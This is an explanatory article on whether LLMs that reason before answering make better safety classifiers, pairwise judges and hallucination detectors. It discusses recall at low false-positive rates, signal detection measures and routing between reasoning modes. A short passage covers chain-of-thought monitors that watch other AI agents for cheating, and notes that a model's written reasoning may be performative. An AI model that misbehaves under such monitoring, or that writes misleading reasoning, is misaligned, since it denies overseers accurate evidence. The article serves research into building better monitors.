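# Does Reasoning Before Answering Make Language Models Better Classifiers and Monitors?

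## What a classifier or monitor does, and what changes when it reasons first

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies and researchers also use them to give verdicts, such as whether a message asks for help with a crime, which of two answers is better, or whether another AI system has cheated on its task. A model can give its verdict immediately or write out some reasoning first, called a chain of thought. The reasoning adds time and cost to every case, and it does not always make the verdicts better.

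A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set. Three common kinds are guard models, monitors and judges. A guard model, such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, screens prompts or responses for harmful content. GuardReasoner is a guard model trained to write its reasoning before the label. A monitor reads another AI system's actions, output or reasoning and flags misbehaviour. A judge scores answers or compares them with each other.

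### How a model yields a verdict

In the simplest setup, the prompt asks for "Safe" or "Unsafe", the model generates one of the two, and a program reads it. The word alone doesn't distinguish a borderline case from an obvious one, but the model also assigns a probability to every token it might generate next, and those probabilities can serve as a score. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), an Apple study on detecting harmful text and fabricated answers, obtains the score by ending the prompt with the start of a structured answer, cut off exactly where the label belongs. It then takes the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token and rescales them to sum to one. If "Unsafe" has probability 0.72 and "Safe" has 0.24, the token score for "Unsafe" is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24) = 0.75. This takes a single forward pass, meaning one run of the input through the layers of the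 network.

With reasoning, the model first writes its chain of thought, and the researchers then add the same unfinished answer. The score now depends on what the model wrote in that chain of thought, so a second run might give a different score. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer by this point, which tends to push the score towards 0 or 1.

The prompt can instead ask for a number, such as a confidence from 0 to 100. This verbalized confidence doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it comes in coarse steps and may not match how often the model is right. A judge that compares two answers only has to pick the better one, without labeling or scoring either, so it doesn't have to decide how bad an answer must be to count as bad.

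### Switching the reasoning on and off

For an ordinary model, "thinking on" means that the prompt asks for reasoning before the label. Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that reach the right result), to write long reasoning before it answers. Such a model reasons by default, inside a thinking block with opening and closing markers. To switch the reasoning off, researchers usually insert an empty block, so that the model starts generating after the closing marker. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models for this on a mix of examples with reasoning and examples with an empty block. Each model can therefore work in both modes, and *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller Qwen3 models inherited these modes from the largest ones.

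As far as their users know, other models have had no such preparation. Chegini and colleagues put empty blocks into two models that reason by default, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used a block containing one sentence, written as if the model were saying it had finished thinking. If a model rarely saw such blocks in training, it may do badly for some reason other than the lack of reasoning, which would make turning thinking on look more helpful than it is.

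An empty block also does not stop a model from reasoning in its visible answer. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found explicit reasoning in 99.9% of the answers that DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave to open-ended questions with its thinking mode disabled. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B generated an average of 4,062 tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with thinking on. This affects verdicts less than mathematics. Lei and colleagues found the least leftover reasoning on yes/no questions, and taking a token score at a fixed position prevents it entirely, because the model generates nothing before the label.

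Commercial models have a setting that controls reasoning. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models gives effort levels from "none" to "max" and lists classification as a common use of "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject that level. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also reject requests to turn thinking off. Outside researchers therefore cannot run a simple on/off test on several of the strongest public models of late 2026. They can run it on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, and on some smaller or older commercial models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5. Even with thinking on, current Claude models may skip the reasoning when a request is simple.

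### Four comparisons that pass for one

The cleanest way to measure the effect of reasoning is to run the same model on the same cases with and without it, and to read the verdict in the same way both times. Any difference then comes from the reasoning, apart from the complications just described.

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is easier to arrange but much harder to interpret, because the two differ in training and often in size. Training alone can change accuracy considerably. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after developers trained them further to return probabilities over a set of options in one forward pass. None of the models wrote any reasoning, yet their accuracy on decisions about video changed by between −6.9 and +5.6 percentage points. A gap of that size between a reasoning model and an ordinary one could therefore have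 nothing to do with the reasoning.

A reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning a model is allowed or told to produce. Comparing a long budget with a short one shows what additional reasoning adds, but measuring the effect of reasoning itself requires a budget of zero as well. Lin and colleagues compared budgets from zero to 2,048 tokens. They had each model write one chain of thought per question, up to the maximum length. For the smaller budgets, they cut that same text short, closed the reasoning block and read the label probabilities. Each shorter chain is therefore the beginning of the longer one, which avoids chance differences between separate attempts. With reasoning, the most accurate models slightly outperformed the best single-pass system, but most models' probabilities got worse.

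A cruder method limits the total number of tokens, reasoning and answer together, and can be very misleading. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that with a 256-token limit, Qwen3-8B solved 87.5% of grade-school mathematics problems without thinking and 18.0% with thinking. In the thinking mode, 98.6% of responses hit the limit, and the few that finished were all correct, so the low score mostly measures interruption. When a model instead sets the length of its own reasoning, it tends to write more on harder cases, so a higher error rate after long reasoning does not show that the length caused the errors.

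The fourth comparison concerns monitors, where "reasoning" can mean either the reasoning of the model being monitored or the monitor's own. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads another model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags what looks suspicious or harmful. Such a monitor can give its verdict immediately, without reasoning first. Korbak and colleagues note that earlier work mostly prompted less capable models to do the monitoring, and they suggest trying reasoning models instead. If a monitor catches more misbehaviour once it can see the agent's chain of thought, it has benefited from better evidence. Testing whether it would also benefit from reasoning about that evidence requires a separate experiment that keeps the monitor's input fixed.

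### Counting the errors

Here, "bad" cases are those a classifier should flag, and "harmless" cases are the rest. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the classifier flags. The false-negative rate is the share of bad cases it misses, or one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. When the classifier produces a score, someone has to choose a threshold above which a case is flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and recall.

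The share of flags that are correct depends on both rates and on how common bad cases are. If a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate checks a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, it flags 900 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones. About 8% of those 10,890 flags are correct. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1% and recall stayed the same, the classifier would flag 999 harmless messages, and about 47% of its flags would be correct. This is why studies of monitors and guard models often report recall at a false-positive rate of 1% or lower.

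The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. The classifier in the example classifies 99.0% of the messages correctly, but a program that flags nothing would classify 99.9% of them correctly.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a classifier's recall against its false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, ROC AUC, is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The area covers every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, including many that no operator would tolerate. Two classifiers' curves can cross, so the one with the larger area may have lower recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

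### Telling cases apart, and being strict

Radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was partly because they needed different amounts of evidence before reporting a finding (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, separates this kind of difference from a difference in skill.

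The theory supposes that every case gives rise to some quantity of evidence, which varies from case to case. The evidence from harmless cases follows a bell curve (a normal distribution), and the evidence from bad cases follows another one, centred higher up. The classifier flags whatever exceeds its criterion. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion c is the distance from the point midway between the centres to the place where the classifier draws its line. Both follow from the two error rates:

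d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. A positive c means that the classifier needs a lot of evidence before it flags, which makes it lenient. A negative c makes it strict. (Psychologists call an observer with a negative c "liberal", meaning quick to say yes, and some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

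Suppose a classifier without reasoning has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. Then z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.10) = −1.28, which gives d′ = 2.56 and c = 0. The table compares this baseline with two possible outcomes when the same classifier reasons first.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the cases are bad | Accuracy if 1 in 1,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
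| Without reasoning | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| More lenient, no better at telling cases apart | 61% | 1.1% | 2.57 | 1.01 | 80% | 98.9% |
| Better at telling cases apart, equally strict | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 | 95% | 95% |

The middle row has a ninth as many false alarms as the top row, and the best accuracy of the three on traffic that is almost all harmless. Raising the threshold would have produced the same improvement, because the first two rows lie on one ROC curve, with an area of about 0.965. The bottom row lies on a higher curve, with an area of about 0.99.

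A shift towards strictness can also raise accuracy without improving the ability to tell the two classes apart. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes two people in a memory test. One recognizes 84% of the faces seen before and wrongly recognizes 16% of the new ones, while the other recognizes 98% and 50%. The first gets 84% of the answers right and the second 74%, but d′, which measures how well each person tells old faces from new, is about 2 for both.

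Changing the prompt can easily shift a language model's criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, varied the system prompt given to 13 models and counted a refusal as flagging the request. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and every model shifted in the same direction. Discriminability changed less, and in no consistent direction. The three commercial models were tested on only about 30 requests each, so the result rests mainly on the ten open-weight models. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a similar test in which models classified texts as AI-written or not. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and left discriminability roughly unchanged. In the other 24,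 the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the stated share. If a sentence in the prompt can shift the criterion, several hundred tokens of reasoning might too, and a study that reports only accuracy or only false alarms will not show this shift.

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, an assumption Stanislaw and Todorov called "particularly suspect". *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models on factual questions and found unequal widths for all three. This can make d′ quite misleading. Suppose the evidence from harmless cases has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evidence from bad cases has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, a slightly larger difference in width than in the most extreme model Cacioli tested. With the threshold at 10% false positives, recall is 64% and the formula gives d′ = 1.64. With the threshold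 at 1%, recall is 44% and d′ = 2.16. The classifier seems to have become better at telling the cases apart, although only the threshold has changed. It is safer to compare whole ROC curves when scores are available. A small difference in d′ means little when a study gives only one pair of rates.

Small test sets cause another problem, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of flagged cases and 1 to the total number of cases. With this correction, a monitor that raises no false alarms gets a false alarm rate of about 1% if it was tested on 50 harmless cases, and about 0.1% if it was tested on 500. That difference alone makes d′ about 0.76 higher on the larger set.

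### What one might expect reasoning to do

Reasoning may help a classifier because it lets the model take more steps before answering. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. Written tokens are fed back into the model and allow further steps, and Korbak and colleagues argue that in the standard architecture any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the written reasoning at some point. Anthropic argues that a model answering in a single pass has no chance to check its work or change its approach. If these arguments are right, reasoning should raise d′, especially when the verdict depends on several linked steps, which fits the finding that chain of thought helps mostly in mathematics and logic. However, the model may often have reached its verdict in the first pass, so that the reasoning merely elaborates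 it. Korbak and colleagues describe written reasoning as an incomplete record of what a model computes. They propose altering the text to see whether the final answer changes, and if it seldom does, the reasoning may be "more confabulated or performative". In that case, reasoning would make the classifier more confident without raising d′, and its criterion could shift either way, depending on whether the text dwells on reasons for suspicion or on innocent explanations. Both accounts could hold for the same model on different cases. For example, it might recognise a plainly abusive message in the first pass but need reasoning to recognise one that is harmful only in combination with three earlier messages.

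## Judging which of two answers is better

Reasoning has worked best in pairwise judging, where a model reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use these judgments to rank models and train new ones. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of language-model judges, describes significant gains in accuracy and fairness from longer reasoning.

Pairwise results are also easier to interpret than most, because a judge that becomes equally stricter or more lenient towards both answers reaches the same verdict. The judge may still favour whichever answer comes first, but researchers can cancel that preference by showing each pair in both orders. Accuracy then mostly reflects how well the judge tells better answers from worse ones, and guessing would score 50%.

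### What the benchmarks contain

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks three common benchmarks down by subject. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons: 984 on coding, 814 on general chat, 740 on safety and 447 on mathematics. In the safety comparisons, the better answer is a refusal if the request is dangerous and a helpful reply if it only sounds dangerous. Most studies merge coding and mathematics into Reasoning and split chat into Chat and Chat Hard. Chat Hard includes traps, such as an eloquent answer that is wrong or an answer to a slightly different question.

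RewardBench 2 has 1,763 comparisons covering factual errors, safety, mathematics, staying on topic and following precise instructions. JudgeBench has 620, half of them college-level knowledge questions from 14 disciplines and the rest reasoning problems, competition mathematics and contest programming.

A benchmark's overall score depends heavily on its mix of tasks. Nearly half of RewardBench is mathematics or code, a far larger share than in most people's conversations with a chatbot.

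### Thinking on and off in small judges

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran three Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking on and off, showing each pair of answers in both orders. Thinking raised accuracy, averaged over the four categories, by about ten percentage points at each size: from 52.0% to 62.0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 67.6% to 77.9% for the 1.7B model, and 79.1% to 89.7% for the 4B.

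They also left thinking off and added other help to the judge's prompt: seven solved comparisons, a rubric (a written list of what to reward and penalise), or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the 4B judge's accuracy in percent and its computation relative to the plain judge.

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
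| Thinking off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Off, with seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Off, with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Off, with a reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Almost all of the gain from thinking comes from the Chat Hard and Reasoning categories, as there was little left to gain in ordinary Chat. The paper's text says the gap is largest in Chat Hard, but its own figures show a larger gap in Reasoning for all three models. Using more computation without reasoning did not have the same effect. Combining several verdicts from the 4B judge tripled the computation but added less than one point.

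Safety is the exception. There, a rubric raised the 4B judge's accuracy by 11 points, while thinking raised it by 3.5. For the 1.7B judge, the rubric added 13 points and thinking added 0.1. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which is to apply a policy. A judge that doesn't know what the policy counts as a good refusal can't work it out by thinking longer. The main comparison doesn't include a judge with both thinking and a rubric, though that would be the natural choice for anyone building a judge.

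The paper's summary compares thinking, which takes "under 2x" the plain judge's computation, with seven examples, which take more than eight times as much. This comparison makes thinking look slightly better than it should. The rubric and the reference answer are closer competitors, and both take less computation than thinking, although the figure for the reference excludes the work of writing it. The estimate also includes reading the prompt, which makes up about four fifths of the plain judge's computation and doesn't change when thinking is on. Generating the text took the 4B judge roughly four to seven times as much computation with thinking as without. This ratio is a better guide to how much longer a verdict takes, because a model reads a prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time.

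Jayarao and colleagues also checked how often the 4B judge kept its verdict after a change that should not matter. When they swapped the order of the answers, it kept its verdict in 83.4% of cases with thinking off and 91.3% with thinking on. When they padded the worse answer with extra words, the figures were 73.9% and 83.5%. Thinking also helped when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one answer, or contained an irrelevant remark about an assistant's volunteer work. Higher accuracy explains part of the improvement, because a judge that is right 96% of the time across both orders can change its verdict on at most 8% of pairs. But thinking lowered consistency on Chat Hard from 85.7% to 83.7% when the prompt attributed an answer to a named system or a human expert.

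These judges apparently still wrote some reasoning with thinking off. Generating the 4B judge's output took 18% to 30% as much computation as reading the whole prompt, including both answers, and generating the 0.6B judge's took 9% to 13%. That is far too much for a bare "A" or "B". Zhang and colleagues explicitly asked their non-reasoning judges for a short explanation before the verdict. Both studies therefore compare long reasoning with a little reasoning, and provide less evidence about judges that write none.

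### Larger judges and other subjects

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as judges, with reasoning turned off and on. Reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. With reasoning, the 1.7B model used about 19 times as many tokens, and the other two used about six times as many.

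The gains were largest in mathematics and coding. They were small on safety and knowledge questions, and reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. With reasoning, the 4B judge used 11.2 times as many tokens on a set of synthetic instructions and 3.4 times as many on a set of safety prompts.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, compared judges with and without thinking, at sizes of up to 38 billion parameters, on questions about images. Human annotators chose the better of two answers on one criterion at a time, such as factual accuracy or conciseness, and the judge had to match their choice. The benchmark has 1,000 of these choices on open-ended tasks such as captions, and 425 on mathematics, science and puzzles with checkable answers. Xiong and colleagues removed the pairs on which three strong judges agreed, so the remaining pairs are hard. The table shows accuracy in percent,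 averaged over the criteria.

| Judge | Open-ended, off | Open-ended, on | Checkable, off | Checkable, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 | 65.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 |

Both 8B judges improved with reasoning, especially on checkable tasks. Neither of the larger judges improved on open-ended tasks. On checkable tasks, one of them gained about ten correct choices out of 425 and the other lost about seven, differences that could easily be chance. Each InternVL judge is one model in two modes, but the two versions of Qwen3-VL were trained separately, which may account for some of the 14-point jump at 8B. All of these judges, in both modes, were told to write a detailed justification before the verdict.

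Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models have already absorbed what smaller ones need to write out. The Qwen3 text judges only loosely fit this explanation, because the 8B model gained more than the 4B model. The trend also comes from models far smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, so it is weak evidence about how those behave. A very large judge might gain nothing on chat but still gain on problems that are hard for it.

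### Does the judge have to solve the problem?

The obvious explanation for the pattern across subjects is that a judge can't tell which of two solutions is right without working through the problem. Zhang and colleagues give an example that depends on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and one, 49, contributes a second factor, so the count is 8. The judge without reasoning preferred the answer with the more detailed explanation, which miscounted the factors of 7 in 49. The reasoning judge did the calculation and chose the other answer.

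When the judge only has to recall a fact, there is nothing to reason through. On a question about why Mars looks red, the judge correctly chose iron oxide over copper oxide both with and without reasoning. On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the judge picked the correct answer without reasoning, but reasoning led it to misread the question and reject that answer.

If reasoning helped a judge only by letting it solve the problem, a judge that was given a solution should no longer need to reason. Jayarao and colleagues came close to testing this by giving judges reference answers. The references raised the 4B judge's accuracy in the Reasoning category from 77.1% to 85.7%, less than half of the way to the 96.1% it reached by thinking. They didn't help the 0.6B judge. Some of the references may have been wrong, and two correct programs can look quite different,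 so a judge with a reference still has to check the answers against it.

Multi-Crit provides another test because it includes a checkable problem only if both answers are right or both are wrong, so knowing the solution doesn't show which is better. The 8B judges nevertheless gained more from thinking on these problems than on open-ended ones. They apparently needed to follow each answer's steps and find the weak step. Checking therefore describes the judge's task better than solving does, and it also covers Chat Hard, where the judge has to compare an answer with the exact wording of the request.

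One result doesn't fit either version. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) trained judges in several ways on the same human preferences, including an ordinary classifier that outputs a preference without writing anything. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, the classifier reached 91.8% in RewardBench's Reasoning category, while the judge trained to reason reached 77.8%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the order reversed, with the classifier at 61.4% and the reasoning judge at 80.4%. The right and wrong answers in this category probably differ in style or layout, which a trained classifier can detect, since it seems unlikely that the Llama classifier was checking proofs and programs in a single pass. If so, high accuracy in the category doesn't show that a judge has checked the mathematics, and such a classifier could fail badly on wrong answers written in a different style.

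### How much reasoning a judge needs

Huang and colleagues suspected that a single difference between the answers decides most comparisons, and that a judge needs only enough reasoning to find it. They had DeepSeek-R1 judge 707 difficult comparisons. For each one, it wrote a long chain of thought followed by a short explanation that summed it up. They trained one version of Llama-3-8B to imitate the whole output and another to imitate only the short explanation, then trained both further by reinforcement learning.

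The version with short explanations scored 84.1% on RewardBench, and the version with full chains of thought scored 78.7%. A third version, which skipped the imitation step, scored 80.8%, so imitating the long chains was worse than not imitating at all. The gap was smaller, 83.2% to 81.4%, with a different reinforcement learning method that used a fixed set of examples. Huang and colleagues did not penalise length during training, because they had seen no consistent benefit from longer reasoning.

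This supports the claim that a judge doesn't have to write very long reasoning itself. But long reasoning may still have been necessary, because DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length before it wrote the short explanations. The experiment also used an 8B model with no earlier training in long reasoning, which may be bad at imitating it. Qwen3 judges, which had that training, gained a great deal from their longer reasoning in the Reasoning category.

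Simply asking a model to reason first can lower its accuracy. Before any of this training, such a prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 68.8% to 58.8% and left Qwen2.5-7B's unchanged. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found the opposite for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy at naming the better of two answers on RewardBench rose from 58.9% to 68.9% when it gave a brief explanation. The two studies used different prompts, and with models this small the wording may matter as much as the reasoning.

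### Paying for reasoning only where it helps

Reasoning often doesn't change the verdict. Jayarao and colleagues' judge gave the same verdict with thinking on and off in 95.5% of Chat comparisons and 73.5% of Chat Hard comparisons. On Chat Hard, only the thinking mode was right in 22.5% of comparisons, and only the direct mode was right in 4.0%. A system that always picked the better mode would therefore use less compute and be slightly more accurate than one that always reasons.

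Zhang and colleagues built a router, called RACER, that tries to make this choice before either mode has run. To train it, they ran both modes on about 40,000 comparisons and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router is a small neural network. It receives a numerical representation of the question and the two answers, and outputs the probability of switching reasoning on. Its training aims to

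maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ C

where E stands for the average over comparisons, r is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, c is the cost of the chosen mode, and C is the budget. Direct judging costs 1 on average. The training procedure puts a price λ on each unit of cost and raises the price while the router overspends. Apart from some deliberate randomness, the router learns to choose reasoning when

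r(reasoning) − r(direct) > λ × [c(reasoning) − c(direct)]

The expected gain in accuracy has to exceed the penalty that λ puts on the extra tokens. With a generous budget, λ falls towards zero, and any expected gain is enough.

A router trained on one kind of question may misjudge another. RACER therefore gives more weight during training to comparisons it handles badly, and optionally to expensive ones, in case later traffic contains more of them. Zhang and colleagues used only the first kind of weighting in the tests on the three benchmarks.

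The clearest figures come from two 8B models, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the direct judge and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as the judge that reasons first. The table gives these figures per 1,000 comparisons.

| | Right verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 673 | 1,000 |
| Reasoning on a random selection | 730 | 2,440 |
| Router, budget of 2 per comparison | 794 | 2,050 |
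| Router, budget of 2.5 per comparison | 804 | 2,450 |
| Always reasoning | 799 | 4,120 |

Always reasoning gets 126 more verdicts right than never reasoning, at an additional cost of 3,120 units. With a budget of 2, the router gets 121 of those 126 for 1,050 units, or about 96% of the improvement for a third of the additional cost. Most of this improvement comes from choosing which comparisons to reason about. At a cost of about 2,450, the router gets 804 verdicts right, while random selection gets 730. Another 400 units add only ten more right verdicts, and raising the budget to 3.5 adds almost nothing further. The router can slightly outperform constant reasoning because it leaves the direct judge some comparisons that the reasoning judge would have got wrong. The two judges are separately trained models, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone, but this doesn't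 change the routing calculations.

A simpler approach is to ask the judge whether it needs to reason. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the three Qwen3 models, and each answered yes more than 99% of the time.

### When the judge scores each answer

A judge can also score each answer separately, say from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score wins. Wang and colleagues tested this method on GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found that giving a brief explanation before the score mostly made the judgments worse.

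The reason lies in how they read the score. A program can take the most likely number, or it can average all nine, weighted by the judge's probabilities. Suppose one answer gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and the other gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6, which clearly favor the first answer. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama-3.1-8B's on 35%. Within those tied pairs, the averages favored the better answer about 70% of the time.

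Writing an explanation first removes much of this information, because the judge then puts nearly all of the probability on the score that fits the explanation. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the scores fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. It fell in every case that Wang and colleagues measured.

Across all four models, both benchmarks and two ways of scoring, averaged scores were more accurate without explanations in most cases. With averaged scores, Llama-3.1-8B was 79.3% accurate without an explanation and 72.7% accurate with one. GPT-4o was 88.0% accurate without an explanation and 87.4% with one, but the difference reversed when the most likely score was used instead of the average (84.0% without and 85.1% with). When the judges had to name the better answer, explanations usually helped, except for GPT-4o on RewardBench.

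The explanations were brief and came from models without special training in reasoning, so the result may not carry over to the long reasoning of a Qwen3 judge. But it does show that whether a model chooses between two answers or scores them separately can matter more than the subject. On RewardBench's mathematics and coding pairs, an explanation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64.6% to 78.3% when it chose between the answers, and lowered it from 81.9% to 70.2% when it scored them separately. A guard model or monitor usually judges only one text, so its task is more like scoring answers separately.

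## Detecting unsafe text and hallucinations at a 1% false-alarm rate

Chegini and colleagues measured how reasoning affects guard models and other detectors that must keep false alarms rare. They ran eleven models with thinking on and off, and recorded both accuracy and recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

The models had two tasks. In the safety task, they decided whether a user's prompt, or a chatbot's response to one, was unsafe. The nine test sets include ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and XSTest. In the hallucination task, they received a question, a source text and an answer, and had to flag the answer as a hallucination if the source didn't support it. The six test sets include CovidQA and PubMedQA (medical research), FinanceBench (company finances) and DROP, whose questions require steps such as counting or subtraction.

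Five models were ordinary ones, from Llama-3-1B to Qwen2.5-32B, which gave either a label alone or reasoning followed by a label, depending on the prompt. The three models that reason by default were QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The remaining three were trained for the task. Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B are existing hallucination detectors, and Chegini and colleagues made a safety classifier by training Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's data, about 128,000 examples that each contain written reasoning and labels. The researchers used token scores except in one comparison with verbalized confidence.

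### Higher accuracy and lower recall

The table shows seven of the nineteen comparisons, averaged over the test sets for each task. Accuracy and recall are in percent, and accuracy uses the default threshold of 0.5.

| | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | ROC AUC, off | ROC AUC, on | Recall at 1%, off | Recall at 1%, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3-8B, trained for the task | 76.9 | 80.6 | 0.884 | 0.855 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
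| Llama-3-8B, as released | 80.0 | 77.7 | 0.882 | 0.862 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 0.879 | 0.882 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 0.872 | 0.858 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| **Hallucinations** | | | | | | |
| Lynx-8B | 71.9 | 83.0 | 0.843 | 0.876 | 46.5 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.7 | 83.8 | 0.889 | 0.906 | 51.0 | 32.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4 | 85.8 | 0.889 | 0.921 | 51.8 | 39.2 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of the 19 comparisons but lowered average recall at a 1% false-positive rate in all 19. Some drops were small. For example, K2-Think's recall on hallucinations fell from 54.4% to 53.3%.

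The trained safety classifier has the best-known gap, catching 40.0% of harmful messages without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Suppose it checks the million messages from the earlier example, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a 1% false-positive rate, it wrongly flags 9,990 harmless messages in either mode. It catches 400 harmful messages without reasoning, so about one flag in 26 is correct, and 138 with reasoning, or about one in 73. Both results are poor, but the default threshold would be far worse for reviewers, because the classifier with reasoning would raise almost 153,000 false alarms to catch 769 harmful messages.

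Training accounts for much of this gap. Before training, Llama-3-8B's recall was 31.8% without reasoning and 29.5% with it. Training on examples that included reasoning raised recall without reasoning by about 8 points and cut recall with reasoning by about 16. The model's accuracy with reasoning still rose, so someone tuning the classifier for accuracy would have missed the drop in recall.

Reasoning raised ROC AUC on hallucination detection for seven of ten models. On safety, it did so for only two of nine, and by 0.003 or less. Chegini and colleagues write that reasoning generally improves ROC AUC, but this is true only of hallucinations. Reasoning seldom made these models better at telling unsafe texts from safe ones overall, so most of the accuracy gains on safety must have another cause.

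The decision threshold probably explains why reasoning can raise accuracy while lowering ROC AUC. On OpenAI Moderation, the trained classifier without reasoning had a ROC AUC of 0.950 but an accuracy of only 66.6%, which suggests that 0.5 was a poor threshold. Reasoning raised its accuracy to 81.4% but lowered its ROC AUC to 0.921. The untrained Llama-3-8B shows the same kind of shift, becoming more lenient with reasoning. Its false alarms on the safety task fell from 1,095 to 453, but its accuracy also fell, so it must have missed many more unsafe texts.

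Reasoning improves hallucination detection, but at false-positive rates above the ones that matter most. Lynx-8B's recall was higher without reasoning at a 1% false-positive rate, about equal in the two modes at 3%, and higher with reasoning at 15% (77.9% with reasoning, 71.6% without). The contrast is more extreme on DROP, where reasoning raised QwQ-32B's ROC AUC from 0.58, little better than guessing, to 0.83, but recall at 1% false positives fell from 7.0% to 6.4%.

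### How confident errors use up the allowance

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to polarization, in which reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1. Without reasoning, the trained safety classifier gave many texts scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and the texts it got wrong tended to have scores in that range. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of the texts it got wrong.

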